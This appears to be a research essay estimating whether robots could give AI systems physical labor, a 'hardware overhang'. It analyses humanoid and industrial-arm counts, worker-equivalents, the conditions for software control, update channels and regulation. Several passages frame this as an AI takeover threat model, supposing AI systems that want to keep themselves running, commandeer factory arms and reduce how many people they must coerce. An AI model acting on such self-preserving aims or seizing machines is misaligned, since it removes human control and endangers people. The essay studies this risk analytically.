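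Most of the gap comes from what IFR counts. To qualify, a robot must look humanlike and operate autonomously in an environment designed for people, though it does not need legs. IFR also leaves out humanoids for consumers and armed forces, and it classifies medical robots separately.

These rules must exclude thousands of machines. Omdia credits AgiBot with 5,168 humanoids in 2025, and Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) credits its rival Unitree with more than 5,500. Together, those two figures exceed IFR's world total by half. Reuters does not list what IFR excluded, but a humanoid that an operator steers through a stage show may fail the autonomy test, and a cheap model for hobbyists would probably count as a consumer product.

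The smaller differences between the market researchers have more ordinary causes. Omdia's January estimate gave Unitree 4,200 units, about 1,300 fewer than the later figure, and correcting this would bring Omdia's total to about 14,300. The estimates also count robots at different stages. Omdia counts shipments, Counterpoint counted installations for 2025, and Denain and Rivière estimated production, so a robot that left the factory in December and reached its buyer in February could be counted in different years.

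IFR's figure is the better guide to how many robots now do useful work without a person controlling them, although IFR's own comments show that even this figure is too high. It is a poor guide to an overhang, because it leaves out humanoids that may have good bodies and lack only a program. The wider counts include those humanoids, but they also include many machines that no program could turn into workers. Counterpoint gives the example of Bumi, a humanoid from the Chinese company NOETIX that costs less than $1,600. NOETIX designed it for conversation and nimble movement, not physical tasks.

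### What the humanoids are doing

Humanoid shipments have grown quickly since then. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly 300 percent more than a year earlier. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100, up from 5,100, according to GDN Online (2026). Counterpoint counted another 16,000 in the third quarter. Manufacturers therefore shipped more than twice as many humanoids in those nine months as in all of 2025, by either of the higher estimates for that year.

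Few humanoid robots do the kind of work that AI systems depend on. Susanne Bieller, IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 that passed IFR's stricter test were not doing productive work. Research institutions had bought them, or companies were using them to generate data for training AI models. She said carmakers were running trials with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants".

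Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026 is similar. Entertainment, performance, research and data production together made up more than 60 percent of shipments, and service roles such as guiding visitors made up about 19 percent. Manufacturing accounted for 13 percent and warehousing for 5 percent, together about 4,000 robots.

TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports a very different breakdown for the same half-year, with industrial and commercial uses making up more than 70 percent. Both breakdowns could be right if "commercial" includes robots that companies rent out for shows, which are a large part of the Chinese market. Even so, the 70 percent figure is of little use for judging how much factory work the robots do.

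This changed little in the third quarter. Most of the growth came from public-facing robots in shops, theme parks and reception areas. For instance, AgiBot's deployment at the Chimelong theme parks in southern China should reach about 1,000 robots by the end of the year. Counterpoint analyst Ethan Qi said factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage, and he expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

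This partly supports the overhang argument, because a humanoid in a laboratory or theme park, unlike a welding arm, can take on new work without stopping anything essential. But entertainment and research buyers mostly want small robots, and Counterpoint names Unitree's G1 and AgiBot's X series as the main models in that market. Small humanoids may not be strong enough to carry a server or tighten a large bolt.

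### Why the total misleads

The robots in the table add up to more than 54 million, but nine in ten of them are wheeled household machines and drones made in a single year. The total also mixes an installed base with yearly sales and counts some robots twice, since a warehouse cart is both a professional service robot and a wheeled one. The bigger problem is that most of these machines lack the hardware for manual work. A robot vacuum cannot lift a part, whatever program it runs. Most drones can inspect things and carry small loads, but they cannot hold a tool against a bolt and turn it.

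The 5 million industrial robots matter most because they have arms that can do useful physical work. But most are fixed in place, so somebody has to bring the work to them or reinstall them elsewhere, and many have no camera.

Industrial robots are also busy. Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark* reports IFR's finding that 59 percent of new robots in 2025 went into handling parts and tending machines, and 16 percent into welding and soldering. An arm that loads a press all day has few spare hours. If a new program gave it another job, a person or another machine would have to load the press. Better software therefore adds labor only where it uses an arm's idle time, makes the arm work faster, or moves it off a job that no longer needs doing.

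The last case could be large in an AI takeover, because AI systems that wanted to keep themselves running would have no use for new cars. They could stop car production and move the welding arms to other work. China installed 59 percent of all new industrial robots in 2025, so its figures give some idea of how many arms this might free. According to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), the car industry there installed 78,900 of the 354,000 new robots, about 22 percent. Electrical and electronics manufacturers installed 96,400, and metal and machinery companies installed 78,700. Arms in those two industries already do work close to what AI systems would need, although some electronics factories may make washing machines rather than servers.

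Even the freed arms would still be in car plants, and none could travel to a mine in Chile, a substation in Virginia or a broken cooling pump. IFR (2026), using 2024 data, puts China's robot stock at around 2 million, about four and a half times Japan's, so a large part of any overhang would be in China.

Robot arms are also few compared with the people who work in factories. The worldwide average is 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one for every 66 people. South Korea has the highest ratio, 1,066 per 10,000, and its factories still employ about nine people for each robot. If every arm in the world suddenly did the work of two people in addition to its current work, the world's factories would need about 3 percent fewer workers. Mining, construction, transport and electricity supply would be almost unaffected.

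### From robots to worker-equivalents

Comparing a count of robots with a count of people requires a common unit. A worker-equivalent is the amount of robot work that replaces one person working 40 hours a week. For each kind of robot,

worker-equivalents = number of robots × share usable for new tasks × (weekly hours ÷ 40) × speed relative to a person

The share usable for new tasks excludes robots that new software could not put to work, for example because they are too weak, lack the necessary sensors, have a closed control system or cannot leave their current job. Speed has to account for failures, so a robot that moves as fast as a person but drops every second part counts as about half as fast, or less if it breaks what it drops.

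The following values are assumptions, because no survey provides these inputs for today's robots. They describe what might happen soon after a large software advance, before anyone had built new machines.

| Kind | Number | Share usable | Weekly hours ÷ 40 | Speed | Worker-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 100,000 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 50,000 |
| Industrial arms | 5,000,000 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 312,500 |

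Humanoids would add 50,000 workers and industrial arms 312,500, for a total of 362,500.

The humanoid inputs are generous. The world probably has about 60,000 humanoids, so 100,000 allows for another half-year or more of growth at the latest quarterly rate. Counterpoint expects the cumulative total to pass 100,000 by 2027. The value of 2.5 for working hours means 100 hours a week, which requires a person or machine to swap or charge batteries all the time. The value of 0.4 for speed means that a robot takes two and a half times as long as a person, which is slower than the expert in the robot maker's own tests but faster than operators managed on any of the household tasks.

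The arm inputs are harder to defend because the usable share is almost a pure guess. A share of 0.05 means that one arm in twenty, or 250,000 in all, could take on work that people now do. An arm with a camera, a suitable gripper and long idle periods would count as usable, unlike one that welds car doors around the clock. Nobody appears to have surveyed factories to count the usable arms.

Adding other kinds of robots changes the total little. If one in ten of the 450,000 service robots sold in the last two years could do new work for 100 hours a week at half a person's speed, they would add about 56,000 worker-equivalents. If a fifth of the 140,000 quadrupeds could inspect equipment for 40 hours a week, also at half speed, they would add 14,000. The total would rise to about 430,000.

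The low end of Cotra's guess at how many people AI systems now need is ten million. The 362,500 worker-equivalents would replace about 3.6 percent of them, leaving more than nine and a half million. If AI systems need thirty million people, the share is 1.2 percent. Either way, far more people would remain than anybody could secretly coerce. The calculation also treats all labor as interchangeable and assumes that every worker-equivalent goes to a job AI systems need, which is far too generous for robot arms fixed in place.

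Robots would cover a larger share of the work if Cotra's guess were too high, or if AI systems came to need fewer people before any robot advance. If the number of people needed had already fallen to a million, the same stock of robots would cover more than a third of the work.

### Which inputs matter most

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any of them doubles the result for that kind of robot. How much each input matters therefore depends on how far its true value could be from the assumed one. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

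| Change to the assumptions | Total worker-equivalents |
|---|---|
| None | 362,500 |
| Every humanoid is usable, not half | 412,500 |
| Ten times as many humanoids | 812,500 |
| All robots work 40 hours a week | 145,000 |
| All robots work 168 hours a week | 609,000 |
| All robots work at a tenth of a person's speed | 75,000 |
| All robots work at a person's speed | 750,000 |
| One percent of arms are usable | 112,500 |
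| A quarter of arms are usable | 1,612,500 |

Raising robots' working hours from 100 a week to the maximum of 168 would increase the total by about two-thirds, and only if no robot ever stopped for repair. Changes in speed could lower the total more than they could raise it. At a tenth of a person's speed, which is about how fast robots did the slower household tasks, all the world's robots would replace fewer people than live in a small city. Robot arms can move faster than people on simple, repeated motions, but existing programs already use that speed.

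Humanoids currently add little to the total work robots could do, despite the attention they receive. Even if all 100,000 were usable and worked at a person's speed every hour of the week, they would do the work of 420,000 people. Their share will grow only as factories build more of them.

The result depends most on the share of arms that new software could use. Raising that share from 1 percent to 25 percent, with nothing else changed, increases the total from about 110,000 worker-equivalents to 1.6 million. Reaching a million would require about 15 percent of arms to be usable, or roughly 750,000 machines. Bringing Cotra's low figure down to a million would mean replacing nine million people. Robots could not do that at the assumed hours and speed, since even all the arms in the world would supply only 6.25 million worker-equivalents.

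If all 5 million arms were taken off their current jobs and worked at a person's speed for 168 hours a week, they would do the work of 21 million full-time workers. This assumes that every arm is in the right place, has the right sensors and gripper, and never needs repair. The figure is useful only as an upper limit, but it shows that the number of installed arms is not enough on its own to rule out the second premise.

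Errors in several inputs would compound. The total falls to about 10,000 with the table's lowest values for hours, speed and usable arms, and rises to about 5.7 million with the highest values and every humanoid usable. Because the range is so wide, 362,500 is only an illustration. But even 5.7 million would leave more than four million people necessary at the low end of Cotra's guess.

The formula also leaves out repairs, which people do now. A robot that replaces one worker but needs a technician one day a week removes only about four-fifths of a job, and the remaining work requires a specialist.

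## Which robots new software could reach

The estimate of worker-equivalents depended most on the share of industrial arms that could take on new work, and that share was close to a guess. It could be low because a developer with an excellent robot policy may have no way to run it on a particular machine.

To count as a controllable robot, a machine has to meet five conditions.

1. It has power and is in working order.
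2. It is on a network that outside software can come through.
3. Its controller, the computer that drives its motors, accepts outside commands or new programs.
4. It has the cameras and force sensors that the new policy needs.
5. It has enough computing power on board to run the policy, or a fast enough link to a computer that does.

A robot that fails any one of these five conditions stays out of reach until somebody fixes the problem, so the losses compound. If each condition rules out 20 percent of the remaining robots, only about 33 percent meet all five.

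### Four machines

The table takes a typical machine of four kinds through the conditions.

| Condition | Older welding arm | Warehouse cart | Humanoid | Car with driver assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and repair | Yes | Yes | Yes, but for short periods per charge | Yes |
| Network | Often only the factory's own | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Accepts outside software | Only through an added interface | From its operator | From its maker, sometimes from its owner | From its maker |
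| Sensors | None for the surroundings | Enough for driving | Cameras, rarely good touch | Enough for driving |
| Computing power | Very little | On central computers | Varies by model | Depends on the year of manufacture |

The welding arm easily meets the first condition, because the production line stops without it and technicians keep it running. It does badly on the rest. It may exchange signals only with a programmable logic controller, the factory computer that controls the order of steps on a production line, and many factories deliberately keep the network these machines use separate from the internet. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy*, an essay from a research firm that covers chips and AI, explains that such arms need little sensing because the factory brings each metal panel to exactly the same spot, and that even a small deviation can spoil the weld.

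Collaborative arms, or cobots, are better candidates for new software. They are weaker and slower than standard industrial arms, but their makers add force sensors and extra cameras so that they can work near people. A worker can teach them a simple task with a tablet or by moving the arm by hand. According to SemiAnalysis, cobots make up about 10 percent of the industrial robots shipped each year. If they made up 10 percent of the 5 million arms in operation, there would be 500,000, but the true number is probably lower because their share has been rising. The earlier estimate assumed that one arm in twenty, or 250,000, could take on new work, which would be at least half of all cobots. If a quarter of all arms were usable, as in the more optimistic case, they would have to include hundreds of thousands of standard arms that lack the sensors.

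Warehouse carts and cars both meet most of the conditions, but only for driving. Neither has a hand.

Humanoids come closest to meeting every condition, since manufacturers build them with cameras and a network connection and expect to change their software often. Touch is their main weakness, and their computing power varies. Like the other robots, they depend on people to charge and repair them. Amazon says that the advanced robots at its new warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, require 30 percent more employees in reliability, maintenance and engineering. If those employees left, even a fleet that met every condition would shrink week by week.

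### How an update reaches a fleet

A remote update to a car or a humanoid usually works like a phone update. The maker builds a software package and adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. It sends the package to a small group of machines and watches for faults, then widens the group. Each machine downloads the package, checks the signature, installs the new version beside the old one and restarts when it is safe. If the new version fails to start, the machine can go back to the old one.

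Downloading new software to a robot takes little time. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer policy from Physical Intelligence with about 5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. At two bytes each, they take up about 10 gigabytes, which downloads in under 15 minutes at 100 megabits per second. Checking that the robots behave properly afterwards takes much longer.

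A developer can also change a robot's behavior without changing the program on it. If a central computer tells each robot in a fleet where to go, updating that computer changes how the whole fleet behaves. A policy can also run on a server that receives the robot's camera images and sends back movements, provided the replies come quickly. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 to cope with delays of up to 240 milliseconds on a robot that takes 50 commands a second, which is enough time to use a server in the same building and perhaps one in a nearby data center. Some of the control still has to happen close to the motors, because a hand that is slipping off a cup must correct its grip in less than a quarter of a second.

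### Amazon's warehouse robots

Amazon provides the clearest case of software that improved a large robot fleet without new hardware. When it announced DeepFleet in 2025, Amazon said the software would coordinate robots across more than 300 sites and cut the fleet's travel time by 10 percent. If the robots only traveled, they could make about 11 percent more trips, which for a fleet of a million would equal adding about 110,000 machines. The real gain must be smaller because robots also wait, load and charge.

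The 10 percent figure is Amazon's own prediction, made at launch. The technical paper, *DeepFleet* (2025), tests how well several models forecast robot traffic. Amazon's researchers held back a week of data from seven warehouse floors and had the models predict every robot's movements 60 seconds ahead. The best model's forecast of the time robots lose to congestion was off by 3.4 percent. Good forecasts should help a planner avoid jams, but the test didn't measure how much they help in a working warehouse.

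The rollout was possible because Amazon met every condition before it had the software. It builds and operates the robots, owns the network and records what the machines do. According to the paper, the robots can only drive forward, turn, load or unload, or wait, and this is true of several generations of machine. One planner can therefore direct them all, without needing touch data such as a gripper would use to detect a slipping box.

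Amazon's work with more capable machines has gone less smoothly. In October 2025 it presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robot arms, on its website (Greenawalt, 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology*). In February 2026 Amazon added a note to the page saying that it no longer uses Blue Jay in its operations but will keep using the underlying technology. The company did not say why it stopped using the system.

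Another Amazon robot, Proteus, moves carts of nearly 400 kilograms at 25 US sites, but only in the dock areas. Amazon has now shown a version that can work across the whole warehouse floor and respond to ordinary spoken or written requests. This version is a new machine, due in Europe in the first half of 2027, according to Davey's Reuters report, *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in $12bln Europe push*. The robots already at the 25 sites may gain some of these abilities later.

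### Tesla's older cars

Tesla promised its customers a hardware overhang. The company began fitting a computer called Hardware 3 to its cars in April 2019 and sold a "Full Self-Driving" package for $8,000 to $15,000, telling buyers that the car already had all the hardware it needed for full autonomy and that the software would arrive by remote update. *Tesla FSD v14 Lite für HW3*, a post on a German technology blog, gives these prices and a figure of about four million affected cars.

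Early in 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD", meaning driving without a person watching. He named memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between memory and processor, as the limit. The German post reports company estimates that Hardware 3 has 12.5 to 15 percent of the bandwidth of its successor, Hardware 4. A neural network has to read its parameters from memory many times a second, so a large network runs too slowly on Hardware 3 however good the rest of the software is.

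In June 2026 Tesla began sending its older cars a reduced version of its newer software, made by training a small network to imitate the large one. These cars had received no major new version since early 2025. Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Rises Premarket* reports that the update improved merging, parking and the response to pedestrians, and that it went to a group of early users, with a wider release planned over the following weeks. The driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over.

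Owners who want more can trade in the car for a newer one or eventually have Tesla refit it with a new computer, cameras and wiring, Asianet Newsable reports. Nobody outside the company knows when refits would be available. Shareholders voted a question about free upgrades into fifth place for Tesla's October 2026 earnings call, but the company answered lower-ranked questions without mentioning it, according to Lambert (2026), *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*.

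Newer cars are a better test of the overhang idea. Tesla's head of AI said on the same call that the software now running in the company's own robotaxis would reach customers' cars around the second quarter of 2027, according to Lambert. *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that Tesla is also aiming for that quarter to let the first privately owned Model Ys join its robotaxi service. If that happens on schedule, a download will let cars that now need a driver operate without one, but Tesla has missed dates for this before.

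The older cars met all the conditions but the fifth, and Tesla took about seven years to say so, even though it had designed the computer, the cars and the software itself. A factory owner who believes an arm lacks only a good policy has much less to go on, because nobody knows exactly how much computing power a policy needs until somebody has written it. A smaller imitation of the finished policy may still run on the old machine, as it did for Tesla, so a shortage of computing power can shrink an overhang without removing it.

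### One policy on different bodies

A robot that meets all five conditions may still be unable to use a policy that works on another robot. A policy learns how a particular robot's camera images and joint readings relate to the commands that move it. On another robot, the wrist camera may sit a few centimetres to the side, the arm may have seven joints instead of six, and the same command may move a much heavier arm.

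One remedy is to have the policy specify the gripper's position and angle, then use ordinary geometry to calculate the joint movements for whichever arm is attached. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) tests this with a policy trained on the UR3, a small six-joint arm. Average success on six tasks was 63.9 percent on the UR3 and 62.2 percent on a seven-joint arm from the company Flexiv in the same scenes, though both rates are too low for factory work.

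A common way of commanding the hand may not be enough. In *LAP*, Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) found that leading policies already using one rarely worked on a new robot, even if only its gripper or wrist camera position differed from those of the training robots. They think this is because most of these policies start from a model that learned about images and language from the internet, and training it to produce abstract motor codes can damage that knowledge. The researchers instead had the model predict movements in plain words, such as "move left 5 cm", while a smaller network learned the fast motor commands.

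The resulting policy succeeded in just over half of its attempts on robots it had never controlled, roughly double the rate of the best earlier policies. When the policy needed further training for a new robot, it matched earlier results with up to 2.5 times less data. It ran 25 times a second on a single high-end consumer graphics card, so meeting the fifth condition need not be expensive. But the success rate is an average over laboratory tasks, and a robot that fails almost half the time needs a person nearby.

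Simulated tests support the same conclusion. *Think Less, Act Early* (2026) moves a policy from one make of seven-joint arm to another without retraining and reports success on 74.3 percent of attempts at one set of tasks, against 61.2 percent for an older policy. Simulators leave out many of the differences between real robots, such as friction and gear wear, so success rates on physical hardware would probably be lower.

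Results are better when the model has already trained on the robot and only the task is new there. Ai and colleagues taught π0.7 to fold laundry on light, low-cost arms, then had it fold shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, which are much longer and heavier. The training data included other tasks on the UR5e arms but no laundry. The policy succeeded in 80 percent of attempts, and ten experienced teleoperators succeeded in 80.6 percent. The teleoperators also knew shirt folding from the smaller robot and had never tried it on the UR5e. π0.7 changed its technique for the larger arms, picking the cloth up from directly above, which suits their shape better, instead of tilting the gripper to press the cloth against the table as operators do on the small robot.

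This is the strongest published support for the idea that a new policy could take over existing arms. Ai and colleagues point out that people could teach skills on cheap arms and transfer them to strong industrial ones, where collecting demonstrations is slow and costly. They report that π0.7's success rate is often above 90 percent on tasks it trained on, but 60 to 80 percent on unfamiliar tasks or combinations of task and robot. All the robots in the study had simple two-fingered grippers, a camera in front and a camera on each wrist, an arrangement that few arms in car plants have.

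Some results also look better than they are because researchers give partial credit. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), from Google DeepMind, tests whether skills transfer between two kinds of two-armed robot and a humanoid called Apollo. In one task, a robot scores 0.8 out of 1 for grasping a belt and moving it towards a hook, without hanging it up. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports a similar measure of progress on nine unfamiliar tasks. The score rose from 38.3 to 55.4 percent after the model watched 10 to 20 minutes of video of a different robot doing the tasks, and to 54.3 percent after video of people. The margins of error are about 10 points, but the method takes very little effort because nobody has to record motor commands.

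### Why robots are not like chips

The compute overhang works because chips are nearly interchangeable. A data center can load the same AI model onto ten thousand processors of the same type, and every copy gives practically the same answers. Moving the model to another company's processor takes engineering work, but that work only has to be done once for each type of processor. A chip can still be too slow for a program, as Tesla's older computers are, but all four million of them are too slow in the same way.

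The pipe-insertion policy described earlier worked well on one arm and nearly always failed on another of the same model. Arms of the same model in different factories also work with different grippers, lighting, fixtures and parts. Researchers cannot cover all these differences between robots and workplaces by collecting more data, because even the largest shared collection of robot data that Zha and colleagues discuss contains only a few dozen types of robot.

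How much this matters depends on whether the policy must be adapted to each type of robot or to each individual machine. If it's each type, a maker that has sold 5,000 identical humanoids can adapt the policy once and send it to all of them. If it's each machine, every factory arm needs its own small engineering project, and factory arms make up most of the world's useful robots. The evidence so far is mixed, and tasks that need precise contact seem to fare worst. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a research group on the safety of AI in robots, conclude that policies of this type still need adapting to each task and each body.

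Humanoids are the robots most like chips. A few companies make them in large batches with the sensors already built in, and their owners have not spent years adapting them to one workstation.

### What a retrofit costs

An arm that fails the third, fourth or fifth condition can often pass after a retrofit, and arm makers have made the third easier to meet. Industrial arms traditionally run programs in their maker's own language, and outsiders cannot change an arm's motion while a program runs. Several makers now sell or publish interfaces that let an outside computer steer the arm, such as ABB's Externally Guided Motion and KUKA's Robot Sensor Interface. Arms from Universal Robots accept a continuous stream of commands from an ordinary computer, which is one reason so many AI experiments use them. In late 2025, FANUC, one of the largest makers, released a driver for ROS 2, a widely used open-source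 framework for robot software.

With such an interface, the AI computer sends target positions, and the original controller still moves the motors and enforces the safety limits. A factory can keep its controller if it is recent enough to support the interface. Older controllers may not support it, and a factory may have to buy a license to turn the interface on.

The rest of a retrofit is physical. A technician mounts cameras, fits a force sensor and a more general gripper, connects a computer with a graphics processor, and tests the arm again for safety. Prices vary widely, but as a rough estimate, suppose the parts cost $20,000 per arm and two technicians each spend a week on it at $100 an hour, which adds $8,000. Refitting 250,000 arms would then cost $7 billion and take 20 million hours of work, or a year's work for 10,000 people. Refitting the 750,000 arms needed for a million worker-equivalents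 would take 30,000 people one year.

These assumptions leave out production lost while the arm is idle, and they could be far too low. A retrofit that repeated most of the work of fitting the arm into its production line would cost much more than $28,000. A large company could afford that, but time and labor are greater obstacles. Tesla still has no public schedule for the cars it has to refit, even though they are nearly identical and it can use its own parts and staff.

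A robot that needs a retrofit hardly counts toward the overhang. An AI system cannot use it until people have installed the new parts, and a rush of orders for 250,000 cameras and grippers would be easy to notice.

### Who can send an update

Who controls software updates depends on the kind of robot. Tesla can change the software in its customers' cars, but owners of older cars cannot make it send them better software. Amazon makes and operates its own robots, so it controls their updates. In a factory, the owner usually decides, often with the engineering firm that installed the line, and the arm's maker may have no connection to the machine after delivery.

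Humanoids could follow any of these patterns. If only the maker holds the signing key, neither the owner nor an outside AI developer can install a different policy. Research laboratories usually want an open interface so that they can run their own programs, but an open interface also makes the robot easier to use for anyone with access to the laboratory's network. When the policy runs on a server, the cloud provider also gains power over the fleet, because it can cut off or replace the policy without changing the robots. Jang's idea of an "almighty brain" that every manufacturer wants would give that power to one software company.

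TechNode reports that Chinese companies shipped more than 97 percent of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026. AgiBot shipped about 8,400 and Unitree about 5,900, together three-quarters of the total. A policy developer that made agreements with both could reach most new humanoids through two update systems. The Chinese government could also pressure two domestic companies far more easily than thousands of factory owners around the world.

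Remote access also affects how quickly people could respond to a dangerous update. Alt and colleagues note that shutting down or reconfiguring a large fleet may require visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes, which limits how fast anyone can intervene. A permanent network link would avoid the visits and let a maker withdraw a bad policy within minutes, but it brings security and privacy risks, and someone could use it to install a bad policy just as quickly. Perlo, Robev and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, add that robots run by AI models inherit those models' security weaknesses, so people other than the maker, owner or cloud provider may be able to control some of them.

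### Rules on connected machines

European law will soon attach more legal responsibility to putting outside software on old machines. The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, covers "substantial modification", which can include digital changes. Whoever makes a change that the manufacturer did not plan takes on the manufacturer's legal duties if the change creates a new hazard, or raises an existing risk, enough to need new protective measures. A factory owner who puts an outside AI policy on a fifteen-year-old arm could therefore have to assess and certify the arm as if the factory had built it.

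The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital components, including most connected robots. From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must report security flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and most of the Act's other duties apply from 11 December 2027. One of these is to supply security updates for as long as people can be expected to use the product, normally at least five years. This encourages makers to keep a working update channel to every machine they sell, so more robots will meet the second and third conditions.

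Both laws apply alongside the EU's AI Act. Perlo and colleagues argue that its overlap with the machinery rules already creates confusing requirements for robots. This confusion would slow a law-abiding company but do little to stop an AI system that no longer obeyed the law.

American rules focus on where the technology comes from. The Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles, completed in January 2025, bars cars with certain Chinese or Russian software starting with the 2027 model year and certain hardware starting with the 2030 model year. The concern, as with robots, is that a foreign company with remote access to many cars could collect data from them or interfere with them. In September 2025, the department opened an investigation into whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security, under a law that allows the president to impose tariffs. Tariffs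 would make new Chinese robots more expensive in the United States, but they would not change who can send software to the ones already there.

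## How suddenly robot software could improve

Robots that can receive software updates improve only when someone writes better software. If robot policies improve by a few percentage points a year, owners, workers and governments will see machines take over one task after another and can respond as they go. The overhang argument depends on much faster improvement.

### How a robot policy works

Most leading policies are vision-language-action models. One is π0.7, the Physical Intelligence policy that folded shirts with a pair of arms even though its training data had no examples of those arms doing laundry. Ai and colleagues describe in detail how it works.

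π0.7 receives images from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, together with up to six earlier frames from each camera, taken a second apart. It also receives the position of every joint and a written instruction such as "peel vegetables". A large neural network, which Google first trained on ordinary images and text, turns all this into an internal description of the scene. A smaller network then produces the movement. It starts with random numbers and adjusts them in five passes until they form a sequence of 50 commands for the joints or the gripper.

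On a robot that takes 50 commands a second, the sequence covers one second of motion. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands, and by then the policy has computed a new sequence from newer images. A simple controller near the motors moves each joint towards its target.

Longer jobs need a second network that takes the overall task, such as cleaning a kitchen, and outputs the next small step, such as opening the fridge door. A separate image model can also generate a picture of what the cameras should see once the step is done, and the policy computes the movements that lead from the present scene to the one in the picture.

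### How developers train a policy

Training begins with imitation. A person teleoperates a robot through a task while a computer records the images, joint readings and commands. Developers then adjust the policy's parameters to maximize the probability it assigns to the person's commands, given the same images and instruction. Skilled operators rarely make mistakes, so their recordings contain few examples of recovering from them. A policy that drifts slightly off the recorded path receives images unlike those it trained on, and may drift further.

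Robots can also improve by trial and error. The robot attempts the task without an operator, and further training makes the actions that led to success more likely. Physical Intelligence published a method for doing this on real tasks in November 2025. The specialist policies it produced were better than policies trained only by imitation at jobs such as making espresso and folding boxes.

For π0.7, Ai and colleagues combined the specialists' attempts with human demonstrations, failed attempts, videos of people doing chores and data from the web. Mixing good and bad examples usually teaches a policy to do something in between. To avoid this, the team labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, its instructions specify quality 5 and no mistakes. In a laundry test, versions trained with these labels kept improving as the team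 added poorer recordings, while versions without them could get worse.

### The strongest results of 2026

π0.7 matched the specialist policies on espresso, boxes and laundry without any extra training for those tasks, and it finished more laundry and more boxes per hour than they did. Ai and colleagues also tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data, where it had to follow three to six instructions in a row. It followed far more of them than its two predecessors.

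It could also do some short tasks for which nobody had collected data, such as pressing the plunger of a French press. Longer tasks, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, worked only if a person talked the robot through each step. The team then trained the instruction-giving network on recordings of this coaching, and the robot did the tasks alone about as well as it had with the coach.

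It is unclear how new these tasks were. The robot recordings contained no air-fryer cooking, but similar appliances appeared in the human videos and in outside datasets. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much data, it is hard to tell which tasks a policy has never seen. Robotics also has no widely accepted benchmark that outsiders could use to check the company's claims, according to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026).

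Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. The model's success rates in the company's own tests, reported in Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, vary widely from task to task. Apollo is a humanoid made by Apptronik, and the Franka Duo is a pair of arms with two-fingered grippers.

| Task | Robot | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Picking objects off a shelf | Apollo, Inspire hands | 76.3% |
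| Picking objects off a table | Apollo, Inspire hands | 68.4% |
| Picking objects off the floor | Apollo, Inspire hands | 45.7% |
| Unscrewing a light bulb | Apollo, Sharpa hands | 92% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | Apollo, Sharpa hands | 36% |
| Closing a trash bag | Apollo, Sharpa hands | 44% |
| Using a dustpan | Apollo, Sharpa hands | 32% |
| Sorting tools into kits | Franka Duo | 78.9% |
| Precise insertion | Franka Duo | 89.6% |

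The same robot hand, running the same program, removed a light bulb more than 90 percent of the time but put it back only 36 percent of the time, probably because the thread has to line up before the bulb will turn. Replacing a bulb requires both steps, so at these rates the robot would succeed at most 36 percent of the time.

Its successor came a little over three months later. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents it as Google DeepMind's most capable model of this kind. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026), the company tested it on more than 200 laboratory tasks, and it succeeded 30 to 100 percent more often than earlier versions, depending on the task, and worked 20 to 30 percent faster. For example, a robot that used to succeed at a task 40 percent of the time would now succeed 52 to 80 percent of the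 time.

The new model also controlled Apollo 2 humanoids on production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. The robots took loose metal brackets from bins and placed them in trays in the order each car needed, with 96 percent success. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory score because the lines were making real cars. But it is a pilot of one task, and nobody outside the company has verified the figure.

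Videos are the weakest evidence because, without success rates, they show only that a robot can do a task once. Genesis AI (2026) released a video of its GENE-26.5 policy cooking a 20-step meal and bundling wires, and claimed human-level manipulation. A robot that is 95 percent reliable at each step would complete 20 steps in a row about 36 percent of the time, so a company could film a perfect run after a few attempts.

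These results improved quickly, but over several releases. A gain sudden enough to support the overhang argument could come from copying a better policy to many robots at once, passing a reliability threshold, or developing a general AI that can control any machine the way a human operator does.

### Copying a better policy

A company can give a trained policy to every robot of the same type on the same day, even if the skill took a year to develop. Human workers each have to spend weeks learning a skill such as wiring a control cabinet, even when a coworker already knows how to do it.

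Something like this already happens on a small scale. In a post hosted by Physical Intelligence, a company that packs orders with robots reports that throughput and reliability rose clearly each time it moved to a new generation of the policy, from π0 to π0.5 to π0.6. These gains did not require new arms. The company still employs a remote team that takes over when a robot gets stuck.

Copying new software to many robots lets them all improve at once, but it doesn't make the improvement larger. The size of the jump depends on how much progress has built up since the last release. If a developer released a new version every few months, owners would see a series of moderate gains. If it instead kept its best policy private for two years and then sent it to every compatible robot, owners would get two years of progress in one update.

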